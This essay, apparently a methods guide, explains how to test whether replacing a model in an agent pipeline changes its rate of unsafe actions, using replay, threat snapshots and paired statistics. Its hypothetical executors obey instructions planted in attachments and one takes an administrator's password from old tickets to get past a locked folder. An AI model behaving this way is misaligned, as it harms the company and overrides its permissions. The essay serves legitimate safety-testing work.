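A replacement model may not support the same decoding settings. According to OpenRouter, Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature or two related settings, and any values sent for them are ignored. A tester who set the temperature to zero for both executors would get no sign that the setting had worked for only one of them. A forum post, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, reports that Anthropic's own service returns an error instead, which is less convenient but much better for a test because it alerts the tester to the difference.

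The same model replaced a reasoning limit in tokens with named effort levels, and there is no exact conversion between 2,000 tokens and "medium". Bazinska and colleagues had to use both in one comparison, with 2,048 reasoning tokens for some models and medium effort for others, and they reported how many tokens each model used. For a decision about installing the new executor, the right settings are those the company would use. To find out whether the new model is less careful in general, the tester could try low, medium and high effort. If the new executor is worse at all three, the lack of an exact match matters much less.

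Keeping the same token limit can also change how much text the executor sees. According to the forum post, Opus 4.7 can need up to 1.35 times as many tokens for the same text, so an unchanged limit could hold up to 26% less of it. If the scaffold drops the oldest text when it reaches the limit, the new executor might lose the line of the ticket that told it which folder to leave alone. The tester could raise the limit so that both executors see the same amount of text, or keep it because the company doesn't plan to change it, but should state which.

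### Keep the old prompts or write new ones?

The prompts in the ticket pipeline have probably been adapted over time to the old executor. Suppose it used to stop halfway through long tickets, so someone added the instruction "complete every step of the plan". The new executor never stops early, and it follows the instruction so literally that it carries out deletions it should have confirmed first. With the old prompts, its unsafe rate is 9%, compared with 4% for the old executor. After the tester removes the instruction and makes a few other changes, the rate falls to 5%.

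Both figures for the new executor are correct, but they measure different things. The 9% is what the company would get from a careless upgrade, in which someone changes only the model's name. The 5% is closer to the best the new executor can do. But it would be unfair to compare that 5% with the old executor's 4% if the tester had spent a week improving the new executor's prompts and no time on the old one's. If the same effort brings the old executor down to 3%, the gap between the two is five points with the old prompts and two points when each has prompts that suit it.

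*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of government AI bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, makes the same distinction. It recommends always keeping the scoring the same, but keeping the prompts the same only when that suits the purpose of the test. If testers adjust prompts along the way, it recommends documenting each change, the reason for it and its effect. The guide is mainly about capability tests and leaves agents to other documents, but this advice is easy to apply to them.

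Prompts can change which model looks better. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on seven sets of questions with five prompting methods. The best method for each model raised accuracy over the standard prompt by about six points on average, with gains of 2.3 points for o3 Mini and 12.6 for Qwen3 4B. The ranking of models changed on five of the seven sets. On one of these, o3 Mini scored 77.1% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 76.3% with the standard prompt, but with the best prompts o3 Mini scored 78.4% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 80.6%. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) also found that tuning prompts changed the rankings and the final choice of model. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which good prompts did not transfer well between models, sometimes even within one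 model family.

All of this evidence concerns performance rather than safety, so the tester can't use it to estimate how much an unsafe rate would change. It does suggest that tuning need not take much effort. In the experiment by Aali and colleagues, asking models to reason step by step accounted for most of the gain, and automated searches for better prompts added almost nothing on average. Aali and colleagues also chose prompts using different questions from those in the final test. The ticket tester should do the same, because a prompt tuned on the test tickets may work only for those tickets. The tester should also decide what the tuning is for, because a prompt that helps the executor finish more tickets may make it less careful.

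The same choice arises with the scaffold. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) audited ten pairings of a model with a scaffold on 210 tasks in areas such as finance, healthcare and office work. The requests were harmless, but each task included tools and records the agents had no permission to use. The auditors checked logs of every tool call, opened record and message between agents against rules the agents could not see. They scored each pairing's safety from 0 to 1, with higher scores for fewer and less serious violations.

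Seven models run in the same scaffold, OpenClaw, had safety scores ranging from 0.34 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.77 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus completed more of the work than Gemini, scoring 0.74 to Gemini's 0.56. Liu and colleagues then ran three of the models in scaffolds made by their own developers. GPT-5.4 had scored higher on safety than Claude Sonnet 4.6 in OpenClaw, 0.53 to 0.38, but it scored lower in the developers' scaffolds, 0.34 to 0.53. They attribute GPT-5.4's drop to the model taking many more actions in its own scaffold, Codex, where it also completed more of the work.

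Someone choosing between two finished products would learn more from a comparison that runs each model in its developer's scaffold. A comparison inside OpenClaw isolates the models better. The company in the example uses neither OpenClaw nor the developers' scaffolds, so it still has to run the swap in its own pipeline.

### Total and direct effects

Even if the tester fixes everything in the table, a new planner changes what the executor reads. A new executor also changes its own inputs, because its first action determines what it sees next, and after a few steps it may be in a situation the old executor never encountered. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), the first agent in a chain read comments designed to push its opinion one way, and later agents formed their views partly from what it passed on. The size of the opinion shift varied fourfold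 depending on which model read the comments.

The total effect of a swap is the change in the unsafe rate when the tester repeats the whole run with the new model and lets all of these consequences happen. The five-point rise in the running example is a total effect. The direct effect is the change in the unsafe rate when the new model decides in exactly the same contexts as the old one. A context is all the text a model receives for one decision.

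To write this down, assume that each run has one decision that can go wrong. Let $q(m, c)$ be the probability that model $m$ acts unsafely in context $c$, and let $D_E$ and $D_{E'}$ be the distributions of contexts that arise when the old and the new executor do the work. Then

$$\text{total effect} = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim D_{E'}}[q(E', c)] - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim D_E}[q(E, c)],$$

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim D_E}[q(E', c) - q(E, c)].$$

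The direct and total effects can have opposite signs. Suppose every unsafe run in the example happens because the executor opens an attachment and obeys text that an outsider planted in it. The old executor opens such an attachment in 100 of its 1,000 runs and obeys the text in 40. The new executor obeys planted text only 30% of the time, but it is more thorough and opens the attachment in 300 runs, so 90 are unsafe. In the 100 contexts where the old executor opened the attachment, the new one would have been unsafe about 30 times. The direct effect is therefore a fall of one percentage point, from 4% to 3%, while the total effect is a rise of five, from 4% to 9%. The total is higher because opening attachments more often adds six points.

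The company should base its decision on the total effect, because it will face all the consequences. The direct effect helps explain the result and identify what to fix. In this case, an instruction to open attachments only when the ticket requires it might help more than a search for another model.

A planner that has no tools of its own can't delete or send anything, so it affects the unsafe rate only through the plan it writes. If the tester froze the plan, swapping the planner would have no effect. Freezing the plan is useful for comparing executors, since each one receives the same plan, and the matched-brief control for sub-agents works this way.

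Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, show that a test can miss a large improvement if it holds one module's output fixed. In their customer-service pipeline, one module rewrote the customer's request, a second planned, a router chose the next tool, and a fourth wrote the reply. They replaced the output of the modules before the router with cleaner output from a stronger model. In one version they then reran the router on the better input, and in the other they kept its original output. Later modules ran again in both versions. With GPT-4o mini in the pipeline, rerunning the router lowered an index of failure by about 1.0 on average compared with keeping its original output. For scale, the average index was 1.87 when the agent's first action was right and 4.69 when it was wrong.

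Improving one part of a pipeline does not always improve the whole. Yoon and Kim identified the router as the largest source of failures, but adding corrected examples to its prompt made the pipeline worse with two of three models, and upgrading the router's model made almost no difference. They suggest that later modules had adapted to the router's usual mistakes. The evidence for this is thin, because their measure of adaptation would also be high if the router worked better with cleaner input.

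### How frozen-state replay works

To measure a direct effect, the tester has to put the new model in the old one's position. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software that can do this, although its main purpose is to find which step caused a failure. In Shah's example, a support agent reads a message with a planted instruction, decides to refund an order, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The refund step only carried out a decision the agent had already made, so it would be the wrong place to look for the cause.

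Shah treats a run as a chain in which every step has the same form:

$$s_k \longrightarrow a_k \longrightarrow o_k \longrightarrow s_{k+1}.$$

Here $s_k$ is everything the model has in front of it when it decides at step $k$, including the system prompt, the tool schemas and all messages so far. The action $a_k$ is a random draw from the model's possible responses to that state, and $o_k$ is the result that the tool returns, which becomes part of the next state. After the last step, the outcome of the run receives a score. This is a causal model because each part depends on earlier parts in a known way, so the tester can change one of them and run the rest forward. The software offers five such interventions:

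- Redraw an action, so that the same model chooses again from the same state.
- Force a particular action, for example making the executor refuse.
- Replace a tool's result, for example with a version of the attachment that has no planted text.
- Edit the context, for example by removing a line from the ticket.
- Swap the model from step $k$ onward.

For a component swap, the tester records a run with the old executor, picks a step, such as the moment after it opened the attachment, and rebuilds the state at that point. Both executors then continue from that state, say, 50 times each. The old executor has to be rerun because the recorded run is only one sample, and the tester may have picked it because it went wrong. Suppose the old executor is unsafe in 40% of its new attempts and the new one in 30%. The swap then lowered the risk from that state by ten percentage points. If the recorded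 run was unsafe, comparing the new executor with that run alone would make the risk appear to fall by 70 points, from 100% to 30%.

Redrawing one step also means redrawing all later ones. If the executor opens a different folder this time, the recorded next action, deleting a file in the first folder, may no longer make sense, so the model has to choose again from the new state at each step. This makes it easy to blame the wrong step. Suppose the executor reads the ticket, then decides whether to obey the planted text, then sends an email. It obeys 40% of the time, and it did so in the recorded run. Redrawing from the decision lowers the chance of a bad outcome from 100% to 40%. Redrawing from the reading step lowers it by just as much, even though the reading made no difference, because the decision is redrawn too.

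Shah's rule is to pick the latest step at which redrawing still makes a detectable difference. In the example this is the decision, because redrawing the email after the executor has decided changes nothing. The rule does not work for failures that need two separate mistakes. For those, the software can use Shapley values to divide the blame between steps.

When the tester swaps the model from step $k$ onward, the two executors start from the same state, but every later state may differ. The result is therefore the total effect for the rest of the run. To get the direct effect of one decision, the tester can score only the next action.

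Shah checked the method on small artificial systems with a known cause, which is a good first test but gives little evidence of how well it works on long runs of real agents. Providers' models can also produce different outputs from the same state, even at temperature zero, so the software reports how often a replay reproduces the recorded action. The software does not cover tools that change the real world.

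Tools cause another difficulty, because a recorded result applies only to the call that the old model made. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes giving a new model the recorded tool results and comparing its reasoning with the old model's at each step. This works if both models would have looked up the same information. If the new executor tries to open a different file, there is no recorded result to return. The software in *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) lets the tester choose which steps come from the record and which run live. It stops with an error if a recorded step occurs more or fewer times than before, but it can miss a change in order.

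Chawla and Koul also show why a replay can't take everything from the record. In six simulated incidents, a test that replayed everything gave the same verdict on the faulty code and the corrected code, because the code being tested never ran. In a model swap, anything the new model can influence after the restart has to run live, in a sandbox restored to its state at that moment. If the executor had already moved half the files, copying the messages is not enough, because the sandbox must also have those files moved.

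OpenAI uses a simpler form of replay on real conversations. It removes the old model's reply, has a candidate model write a new one, and counts undesired behaviour in the new replies. Because the conversations are real, the test cases resemble actual use, as the company's would if it replayed last month's tickets. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes running the same measurements on real traffic after release to check the predictions made from the replays.

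### Threat snapshots

A tester checking for a particular kind of attack can build the frozen state by hand. Bazinska and colleagues define a threat snapshot as one moment in an agent's run when an attacker could influence the model. Each snapshot contains a description of the agent, the full context at that moment, a place to insert the attack, and a rule that scores the model's response from 0 to 1. Since a model receives everything it needs with each call, the tester doesn't have to run the earlier steps. For the ticket pipeline, a snapshot could capture the moment just after the executor opens an attachment, and the rule could check whether the executor's next action would send data out of the company.

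The researchers built snapshots for ten agents, each at three levels of defence. The basic level had minimal security instructions. Another had a stronger prompt and often more harmless text in the context. The third added a judge to the basic level and used the same model for the agent and the judge. Changing the model at that level replaces both, so the result is not the effect of replacing one component.

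To collect attacks, the researchers ran a game in which 947 people tried to break the agents, which used seven different models. The players produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. The researchers retried the successful attacks on all seven models and kept the strongest seven for each agent and level. These 210 attacks became the $b^3$ benchmark. Each agent faced its 21 attacks five times at each of the three levels, giving 3,150 scored responses per model.

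The study tested 34 models, some of them with reasoning both on and off. Reasoning made most models more secure, with exceptions among the very smallest. Larger models were not reliably more secure than smaller ones from the same family, and the most secure model overall was a small one, Claude Haiku 4.5. More capable models tended to do better, but two of the most capable ranked only eighth and fourteenth. The order also changed with the type of attack, so the company should give more weight to results on snapshots that resemble its own tickets than to the overall ranking.

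Bazinska and colleagues argue that a model that is weak in a single step will also be weak in longer attacks. That seems plausible for the model itself, but it doesn't establish which pipeline is safer. A good reviewer may stop a weak executor's mistakes, and the new executor in the attachment example would score better on the snapshot but still cause more harm. The researchers acknowledge part of this problem when they say that a snapshot can't show how likely a poisoned document is to reach the model.

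### Testing the scaffold without a model

Snapshot tests leave out most of the pipeline, but much of it can be tested without a model. In *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) divided a working ordering agent into layers, including routing, memory, safety and the rules for passing a case on. Each layer has its own checks, which run on ordinary code with no language model, so the same code always gives the same result. When they deliberately damaged seven of the layers, one at a time, the separate checks located faults that a single overall score hid. The method also gives no score to a layer that the tests never used, instead of letting it pass by default.

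In a swap test, the tester uses these checks to confirm that the scaffold is still the same. They don't test whether the new executor is safe. If the permission checks pass before the old executor's batch but fail before the new one's, the rise from 4% to 9% may have nothing to do with the model.

### States that only the new model would reach

A replay can start only from states that someone has recorded or thought of. Suppose the new executor, when it can't open a folder, looks for an administrator's password in old tickets and uses it. The old executor always gave up at that point, so none of its runs, however many are recorded, contains a state in which the executor holds the password. A replay that starts from a later point in those runs therefore can't show what the new executor would do with it.

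The recorded text can also affect the two models differently, because one of them wrote it. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had nine models finish conversations begun either by themselves or by another model. On a test of following instructions that build up over three turns, GPT-5-nano scored 13 points higher when the earlier replies were Claude Sonnet 4.5's rather than its own. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about eight points lower after GPT-5-nano's replies than after its own. About a quarter of the pairs showed a clear change, compared with the one in 20 expected by chance.

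Longer runs show a similar problem. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through coding tasks. On the tasks where a switch took place, Claude Haiku 4.5 alone solved 60.7% and the stronger Opus 4.7 alone solved 79.2%. When Opus took over with the full record of Haiku's work, it solved 69.2%. The stronger GPT model in the study recovered 36% of its advantage after taking over, but 84% when it received the edited files without the earlier messages. These experiments measured success, not safety, but a careful executor might likewise continue a reckless plan because it finds the plan half finished in its own history. A replay would then make the executor look less safe than it would be if it had handled the ticket from the start.

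The tester can reduce both problems by recording runs from each executor and replaying both executors on both sets. In the attachment example, if it makes no difference who wrote the earlier text, the expected unsafe rates are:

| Source of the contexts | Old executor decides | New executor decides |
|---|---|---|
| Old executor's runs | 4% | 3% |
| New executor's runs | 12% | 9% |

The new executor is safer in both sets of contexts, but its own runs contain three times as many dangerous attachments. If each executor had instead done better on its own runs than the other did, the tester should suspect that unfamiliar text was affecting the results. The tester could observe the search for a password only in the new executor's full runs, and may need many of them if the executor does this only once in 500 tickets.

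## How is a model effect told apart from run-to-run variation?

The ticket pipeline can delete a file in one run but not in another, even with the same ticket and the same three models. Any comparison of two executors includes some of this variation, so the tester needs to know how large it is before attributing a difference to the new model.

### Why identical runs differ

The most obvious cause of run-to-run variation is sampling. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and at temperatures above zero the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token, identical requests often produce different replies.

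The usual explanation is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the computer adds it to such a large number, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. The AI company Thinking Machines argues in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that rounding can't fully explain the variation, because a graphics processor (GPU) that repeats the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times gives exactly the same result every time.

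A provider processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the batch size changes from one request to the next with demand. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the batch size affects how the server divides up its long sums, and therefore how it rounds them. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines' conclusion that changing batch size is the main reason nearly all hosted models give varying replies. A forum summary, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different replies, and that software whose sums do not depend on the batch size produced only one.

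Rounding errors are tiny, so they matter mainly when the model is nearly undecided. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran the same prompts 50 times alongside other prompts and measured how much the token probabilities moved. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The pattern was much the same for four small models and four kinds of GPU, and the movement grew with the batch size. If a model is choosing between two tokens with scores $z_1$ and $z_2$, the probability of the first is

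$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)}},$$

and a small change $\delta$ in the gap between the scores changes $p$ by about $p(1-p)\delta$. With $\delta = 0.1$, a probability of 0.5 moves by 2.5 percentage points and a probability of 0.99 by only 0.1. An executor that is almost equally inclined to delete a folder and to ask first could therefore go either way, even at temperature zero, depending on what other customers are doing.

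Tools also add variation. A search may return files in a different order, or a command may time out because the machine is busy. If a language model grades the logs, it may give the same log a different score the second time.

A team that hosts its own models can remove the variation caused by the server. LMSYS offers a deterministic mode in SGLang, its software for running models. The results would be easier to reproduce, but they would apply only to the exact tickets tested. If a deterministic executor handles a ticket safely once, it will do so every time the tester repeats that ticket, even if it came very close to deleting the folder. The tester would have to vary the ticket to discover that it came so close.

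### How one token changes a whole run

An agent bases each decision on the text so far, including what it wrote itself, so a small difference between runs can grow. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) traced this in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests that check each solution. In one case, two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one run set out to find a particular piece of code and the other to check the source code more generally. The first run then searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory and succeeded.

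Most repeated runs diverge early. For the model DeepSWE-preview, the median first difference came at token 5 at its usual temperature and at token 56 at temperature zero. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes the same effect in reasoning models, where rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of thought and answers.

In the ticket pipeline, the executor might begin one run by listing the folder and another by opening the attachment. Only the second run exposes it to the text an outsider planted in the attachment, so a trivial difference in the opening sentence could determine whether the run is safe.

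### How large the variation is

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 problems, for a total of 60,000 runs. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart. Someone who ran each problem only once could have reported any of the ten scores, and might easily have mistaken a lucky run for a better model.

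Temperature zero did not make the scores more stable. For Qwen3-32B in one scaffold, the standard deviation between runs rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. The setting can also change what the tester is measuring, which is another reason to test with the company's own settings. In the same scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at its usual temperature and only 20.4% at temperature zero.

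Results on individual tasks are even less predictable than the overall score. In the other scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of problems on average. In five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of problems at least once but only 15.5% every time, so about 37% would have both successes and failures. Similarly, an executor that handles a ticket safely once may get it wrong on the next attempt.

These figures measure task success, and they don't apply directly to the ticket pipeline because an unsafe rate near 4% has less room to vary than a success rate near 35%. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) reports a figure for safety. Its agents answered questions from a store of files that contained forged records, and the paper measures how often an agent that could answer correctly adopted the false answer instead. The two results for the same fact disagreed in 13.0% of 3,652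 pairs of repeated measurements.

A disagreement rate of about 13% between runs is compatible with quite different patterns. Every fact might have had about a 7% chance of a harmful answer, since $2 \times 0.07 \times 0.93 \approx 0.13$. Or the agents might have answered 74% of the facts the same way every time and had a 50% chance of a harmful answer on each of the others. With 180 facts, about 23 would change between two measurements, but many of these changes will cancel in the overall rate because they go in opposite directions. If the directions were random and independent, the difference between the two totals would have a standard deviation of about 4.8 facts, or 2.7 percentage points.

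A real improvement can be smaller than run-to-run variation. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had three coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each agent 52 times with a smaller model and 52 times with a larger one from the same family, then scored the finished programs on flights the agents had never seen. The larger model raised the average score by 0.0091, while repeated runs of a typical agent and model had a standard deviation of 0.0107. The improvement was clear over that many runs, but in a comparison of one run of each model, the smaller model would have come out ahead 28% of the time. The experiment measured the quality of the programs, not their safety.

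Some of the variation can come from the grader. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge whether agents completed tasks that involved images and tools. They repeated the whole test three times for two agents, and separately had the judge grade one fixed set of logs three times.

| Agent | Standard deviation, whole test repeated | Standard deviation, only the grading repeated |
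|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.21 points | 0.95 points |
| Kimi 2.6 | 0.70 points | 0.79 points |

Repeating only the grading produced nearly as much variation as repeating the whole test. For Kimi it seemed to produce more, which is implausible because repeating the whole test also repeats the grading, but three repeats are too few to measure a standard deviation well. The results still suggest checking the grader separately, and regrading saved logs is much cheaper than running the agents again. These figures again concern task success, and they cover only random changes in the grader's verdicts. Repetition can average out those changes, but not a consistent preference for one model's style.

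### Variation that a whole batch shares

Repeating runs reduces random error only if the errors are independent from run to run. Suppose a provider's servers behave slightly differently on Tuesday, and the tester runs each of 200 tickets five times that day. The difference could affect all 1,000 runs, and running each ticket 50 times that day would not remove it.

In *The Price of an Explanation*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026) estimated how much one system's results varied between runs. The system solved visual puzzles by having a language model write programs, then searching for better versions with further help from the model. They ran it eight times on 120 puzzles, with the same starting programs and the same random choices in the search, so only the model's later replies could differ. The number of puzzles solved, counting partial credit, ranged from 63.3 to 68.3, with a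 standard deviation of 1.86.

They attributed about 0.9 of this to noise that differs between repeats within a run and 1.63 to an offset that the repeats share. The two combine as $\sqrt{1.63^2 + 0.9^2} \approx 1.86$. If the tester makes three repeats within one run, only the 0.9 shrinks, and the standard error becomes

$$\sqrt{1.63^2 + \frac{0.9^2}{3}} \approx 1.71.$$

Averaging three fully independent runs would have reduced the standard deviation from 1.86 to $1.86/\sqrt{3} \approx 1.07$. The 1.86 is a rough estimate because it comes from only eight runs, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2 to 3.8. Wang and Mannby report that their safety results varied more from run to run than sampling noise would explain, which is what a shared offset would produce.

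Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues found a similar problem with the starting programs. The standard deviation was 0.19 puzzles when they repeated the search four times from one set of starting programs, but 2.24 when they had the model write new ones each time. The first figure would have made their result look more than ten times as precise as it was. Similarly, if a tester saves one plan per ticket and runs the executor on it repeatedly, the results might look very stable only because the test leaves out the variation in plans.

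### A procedure for comparing two executors

The tester can deal with most of these problems through the way the runs are organised.

1. Prepare three sets of runs: the old executor, the old executor again, and the new executor. The first two form the null swap.
2. Interleave them. For each ticket, run all three sets close together in time and in random order, restoring the files and accounts before every run.
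3. Pair the results by ticket, so that each ticket serves as its own comparison.
4. Average the repeated runs of each ticket within each set, then subtract the old executor's average from the new one's.
5. Analyse these differences with a paired permutation test or a bootstrap over tickets, and do exactly the same for the null swap.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran the smaller model the day before the larger one instead of interleaving them, and had no record of which version the provider was running. A difference between the two days could therefore have affected their comparison, although nothing suggests that it explains the whole improvement.

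If the executors come from different providers, interleaving is less effective because one provider may be busy when the other is not. The tester should then repeat the whole comparison on several days and check whether the difference persists. Repeating the null swap on those days also shows how much the old executor's results vary when the model stays the same.

Pairing removes the variation that comes from some tickets being more dangerous than others. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues paired their starting programs. They gave both methods the same three sets of programs, calculated the difference between the methods for each set, and averaged the three differences. A lucky set helped both methods, so taking the difference cancelled much of the luck.

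### A worked example

Suppose the tester has only eight tickets and runs each one five times in each set. The table gives the number of unsafe runs out of five.

| Ticket | Old executor | Old executor again | New executor | New minus old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | +5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | +4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
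| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 5 | 13 | +9 |

For simplicity, the last column compares the new executor with the first set of old runs. The new executor was unsafe in 13 of 40 runs and the old one in 4 of 40, so the average difference is $9/40$, or 22.5 percentage points. In the null swap, the total changed by one run, and no ticket's count changed by more than one.

The permutation test assumes that the swap makes no difference. In that case, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, and each ticket's difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. Six of the differences are not zero, so there are $2^6 = 64$ equally likely combinations of signs. The tester counts how many give a total of at least 9 or at most −9.

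For a total of +9 or more, the 5 and the 4 must both be positive, and the four differences of size 1 must add up to zero or more. Of the 16 ways to assign signs to those four, 11 meet this condition. Another 11 combinations give −9 or less. The p-value is therefore $22/64$, or about 0.34. If the swap made no difference, a total this large in either direction would occur about a third of the time. With 200 tickets there are too many combinations to list, so a computer tries several thousand at random.

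The bootstrap gives a range for the size of the effect. The tester draws eight tickets at random from the eight in the table, allowing repeats, and averages their differences. After many such draws, the middle 95% of the averages run from about −5 to 53 percentage points. Eight tickets are too few for this method to be reliable, but the range shows how little the test has settled.

### Why repeated runs are not extra tasks

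A tester who ignored the tickets and compared 4 unsafe runs out of 40 with 13 out of 40 would instead conclude that the new executor is clearly less safe. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two such counts, gives a p-value of 0.027, and a standard 95% interval for the difference runs from about 5 to 40 percentage points.

This calculation treats the 40 runs as 40 separate tickets. Nine of the new executor's 13 unsafe runs came from tickets 1 and 2. On the other six tickets, each executor was unsafe in 4 of 30 runs. If the tester had written two different tickets in place of tickets 1 and 2, the effect might have disappeared. Running ticket 1 a hundred more times would show how the new executor handles that ticket, but would give almost no evidence of how it would handle the next ticket an employee files.

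The tester can also check whether the executors behave differently on these eight tickets by shuffling the runs between the executors within each ticket and counting how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. The p-value is about 0.02, so the executors probably do behave differently on these tickets. But there is too little data to show that the new executor is less safe on tickets in general. The sensible next step is to read the logs for tickets 1 and 2 and write more tickets like them.

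The same issue affects the running example, where the unsafe rate rose from 4% to 9% over 200 tickets with five runs each. If all the runs were independent, a 95% interval for the increase would run from about 2.9 to 7.1 points. At the other extreme, if the five runs of each ticket always agreed, the 1,000 runs would contain no more information than 200, and an unpaired analysis would give an interval from about 0.2 to 9.8 points.

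Pairing can recover some of the lost precision. In the second case, the old executor is unsafe on eight tickets and the new one on 18. If the 18 include all of the old executor's eight, the paired interval runs from about 2.0 to 8.0 points. So the new executor clearly breaks the two-point tolerance if the runs are independent, but the result may become borderline once the tester accounts for repeated tickets.

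With one run per ticket, the permutation test reduces to an exact McNemar test, which uses only the tickets whose verdict changed. Wang and Mannby used this test, along with bootstrap intervals, to compare different messages to the same model on the same 180 items. Claude Opus 4.6 gave harmful answers 3.9 percentage points less often with one message that claimed expert authority than with no message. The interval ran from −10 to +2, so the message may have had no effect.

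### Outputs that are not simply safe or unsafe

Some outputs can't be scored simply as safe or unsafe. If the tester replaces the planner, for example, the text of the plans changes first, and the tester may want to know whether the new plans differ from the old ones by more than the old ones differ from each other. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, describe a test for this that works for a change of model as well as a change of prompt.

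The tester takes one ticket and collects $k$ plans from each planner, $y_1, \dots, y_k$ from the old one and $y'_1, \dots, y'_k$ from the new one. A function $s$ gives a similarity score to any two plans. Rauba and colleagues convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compare the lists. The tester then forms two collections of scores:

$$P_0 = \{s(y_i, y_j) : i < j\}, \qquad P_1 = \{s(y_i, y'_j)\}.$$

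$P_0$ contains the similarities between pairs of old plans, and $P_1$ those between an old plan and a new one. If the planners behave alike, the two collections should look much the same. The test measures the distance between them as a single number $T$, which is also the effect size.

To check whether $T$ is larger than chance would produce, the tester pools all $2k$ plans, splits them at random into two groups of $k$, and recalculates $T$. The tester repeats the random split $B$ times. If $c$ of the splits give a value at least as large as the original, the p-value is $(1 + c)/(1 + B)$. This needs no further model calls, which are usually the main cost.

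The tester has to shuffle the plans, not the similarity scores. With 20 plans from each planner, $P_0$ has 190 scores and $P_1$ has 400, but all 590 come from the same 40 plans. Treating them as separate observations would be the same mistake as counting five runs of one ticket as five tickets.

A result that isn't significant shows only that the test found no shift in what $s$ measures. The test may also miss real changes. In a poster on the same work, Rauba and colleagues report testing eight models with some changes that should affect the output and some that shouldn't. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the test flagged between 2% and 23% of the changes that should have affected the output. This may be partly because some of the models didn't respond to the change, which would leave nothing to detect.

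The choice of $s$ strongly affects whether the test detects changes that matter for safety. Two planners with different writing styles will probably produce a significant result even if their plans lead to the same actions. But if the new planner writes almost the same plan and leaves out "make a backup first", the similarity score may hardly change. Since the method accepts any similarity function, the tester could instead compare the actions and permissions that each plan calls for. Testing 200 tickets separately at the 5% level would produce about ten false alarms on average even if the planners were identical, so the tester needs to correct for the number of tests. Even a clear result shows only that the plans have changed, so the tester still has to run the executor on them to find out whether the change does harm.

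## How many tasks, runs and swaps are enough?

Eight tickets were too few to show whether the new executor was less safe in general, and running them more often would not have helped much. When planning a test, the tester has to choose how many tasks to write, how many times to run each one, and how many configurations (assignments of models to roles) to try. More tasks reduce the uncertainty about tickets outside the test, and more runs reduce the uncertainty about each ticket in it. Only trying more configurations can show whether the result would hold with other models.

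### The variance of a paired difference

For ticket $i$, let $a_i$ be the probability that a run with the old executor is unsafe, and $b_i$ the same probability for the new one. The true difference is $d_i = b_i - a_i$. The tester observes only the share of $R$ runs that are unsafe with each executor, not $d_i$ itself.

A single run that is unsafe with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, so the average of $R$ independent runs has variance $p(1-p)/R$. The observed difference on ticket $i$ therefore varies around $d_i$ with variance

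$$\frac{a_i(1-a_i) + b_i(1-b_i)}{R}.$$

Let $w_A$ be the average of $a_i(1-a_i)$ over tickets and $w_B$ the average of $b_i(1-b_i)$. The noise from repeated runs then has an average variance of $(w_A + w_B)/R$. The true differences also vary from ticket to ticket, since the new executor might be much worse with attachments and no worse with deletions. Call their variance $\sigma_d^2$. The two sources of variation are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and averaging over $N$ independent tickets divides the sum by $N$:

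$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_d^2 + \frac{w_A + w_B}{R}\right).$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the same result in different notation. Writing more tickets shrinks both terms, while running each ticket more often shrinks only the term that contains $R$.

### A worked sample size

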